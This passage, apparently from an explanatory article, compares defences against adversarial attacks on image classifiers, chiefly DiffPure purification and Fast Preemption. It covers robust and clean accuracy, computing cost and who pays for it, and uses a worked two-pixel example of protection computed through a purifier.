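The figures also can't be compared with DiffPure's lower scores under adaptive attack, because the attackers had different knowledge of the defence. Li and colleagues measured 45.8 per cent for DiffPure against an informed attacker, using exact gradients through the purifier and an ordinary classifier. Fast Preemption's 86.5 per cent was against an uninformed attacker, so the gap of about 40 points can't be treated as its advantage over DiffPure.

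The closest figure for preemption against an informed attacker is the 76.2 per cent accuracy that remained after Preemptive Reversion. Almost all of that came from the classifier, which had 74.0 per cent robust accuracy without any protection. DiffPure's 45.8 per cent came almost entirely from the purifier, since the ordinary classifier behind it had no robust accuracy. The preemptive system therefore kept more accuracy, although the purifier contributed much more to its system's result. The attacks and classifiers differ too much to say which defence would add more to the same classifier.

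Putting DiffPure in front of the stronger classifier might not combine the two advantages, because the three defences in the table above made robust classifiers weaker. Finding out whether DiffPure does the same would require an exact attack through it.

### Accuracy, time and who pays

The defences' drawbacks are easier to compare because most of them don't depend on the attack. The table gives the change in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, and the computing time per image. The classifiers and hardware differ, so small differences mean little.

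| Defence | Who runs it | Change in clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Preemption | Owner, once | +2.0 | 0.04 seconds |
| Moon and colleagues, 100 steps | Owner, once | −1.6 | 28 seconds |
| DiffPure, full version | Service, every image | −4.5 | 10.6 seconds |
| Anti-adversary step | Service, every image | About 0 | 8 times the classifier alone |
| Hedge Defense | Service, every image | −0.5 | 46 times the classifier alone |

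For the two preemptive methods, the change in clean accuracy depends mainly on the network that labels the images. A service could itself classify ordinary images with a more accurate network, so Fast Preemption's gain doesn't come purely from protecting images before an attack.

DiffPure lowers accuracy on clean images, which affects everyone who uses the service, including people whose pictures nobody attacks. Suppose the classifier would label 970 of 1,000 clean images correctly. After purification, it labels about 925 correctly, or about 45 fewer. The service benefits overall only if attacks are common or damaging enough. When an owner protects their own pictures, accuracy on other people's pictures does not fall.

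Time matters more to a service because the total computation grows with traffic. At 10.6 seconds per image, purifying a million small images a day would occupy about 123 V100 graphics processors full time. ImageNet-sized images would take longer. The one-step purifier that Li and colleagues tested would need less than one RTX 3090, so purification doesn't have to require this much computation.

Fast Preemption would take about 11 hours of A100 time for the same million images, divided among their owners. An owner protects each image once, however many services later classify it, whereas every service that relies on purification has to purify each upload itself.

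Unlike services, owners also have to consider how the protected image looks, because people see it. In Wang and colleagues' user study, the rare failures came from small perturbations that became visible on smooth backgrounds, especially after sharpening.

### Purifying an image that was already protected

The service can purify a photograph that its owner has already protected. In the two-pixel example, the purifier averages the pixels, which removes the ordinary protective change. Image B starts at (0.9, 0.9), and the owner moves it to (1.0, 0.8). An informed attacker then raises both pixels by 0.1, to (1.1, 0.9). The purifier returns (1.0, 1.0), just as it would have if the owner had done nothing. The score is −0.05, and the classifier gives the wrong label.

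An owner who knows about the purifier can do better by using the gradient of the whole system. After purification, the score is 0.95 minus the average pixel value, so the best protective change lowers both pixels by 0.1. This moves B to (0.8, 0.8) and raises its score to 0.15. The attacker can raise the average by at most 0.1, which leaves a score of 0.05, so B keeps its label.

| Score for image B | No protection | Ordinary protection | Protection computed through the purifier |
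|---|---|---|---|
| Image sent | (0.9, 0.9) | (1.0, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| Purified, no attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Informed attack, then purified | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Attack on a service that does not purify | −0.65 | 0.05 | −0.55 |

The last row shows that protection designed for the purifier is nearly useless at a service without one. For B, no protective change within 0.1 works at both kinds of service. B survives at the purifying service only if the changes to its two pixels add up to less than −0.1. Since x₂ can fall by at most 0.1, x₁ has to fall as well. But B survives at the other service only if x₁ rises by more than 0.083.

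Image A starts with a larger margin, and the ordinary change protects it in both cases. The conflict therefore affects images near a boundary, which most need protection. An owner who doesn't know which classifier a service runs is unlikely to know whether the service purifies images.

The approach is more practical when one organisation controls both the protection and the purification, as when a company owns a camera and the server that receives its images. The company could include the purifier in its search for a protected image and minimise the worst loss of c(g(x)) around that image. This would be extremely slow with Moon and colleagues' search and the full DiffPure. The search takes 2,100 gradients per image. If each gradient were averaged over 20 runs of a 100-step purifier, the search would need 4.2 million forward passes through the denoising network, about ten times as many as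 the attack that Li and colleagues used.

Fast Preemption needs far fewer gradients, using 20 noisy copies in each of three steps, or 60 in total. Running a 100-step purifier once on every copy would take 6,000 passes, while a one-step purifier would take 60. The protection would then depend on the service keeping a similar purifier, since the change made to the image might not suit a different one.

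### Why the combination still did better

In the test by Wang and colleagues, accuracy with both defences was 89.1 per cent, 2.6 points higher than with Fast Preemption alone and 11 points higher than with DiffPure alone. The gain is surprising because the protective change came from a surrogate without a purifier, so by the logic of the two-pixel example, DiffPure should have erased it.

Part of the explanation is that DiffPure, unlike the averaging purifier, can keep some of a protective change that resembles a natural feature, such as a stronger outline on a car. The 11-point gain over DiffPure alone is good evidence that this happened, because a fully erased change would have produced no gain.

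The attacker's lack of knowledge explains the rest. An ordinary attack moves the protected B from (1.0, 0.8) back to (0.9, 0.9). The purifier leaves it unchanged there, and the classifier labels it correctly. Using both defences does no harm in this case, and a real purifier can also remove part of an attack that the protection failed to stop. With Fast Preemption alone, 13.5% of images were mislabelled, and adding DiffPure cut that by about a fifth.

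An informed attacker could start from the protected image, without trying to recover the original, and compute the attack through the purifier. The purifier would weaken the protective change along with the attack, and the attacker would look for the directions that the purifier compresses least. Under this kind of test, AID-purifier's apparent gain of 6.7 points became a loss of 5.5 points. A similar reversal could easily eliminate the 2.6 points that DiffPure added to Fast Preemption.

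Liang and Pun describe sharpening as complementary to test-time defences too, but that probably depends on the purifier. A blur filter would undo much of the sharpening. FreqPure regenerates fine detail, so it would discard most of the detail the owner had sharpened. A purifier that doesn't change fine detail would preserve the protection, but it would also leave more of the attack in the image.
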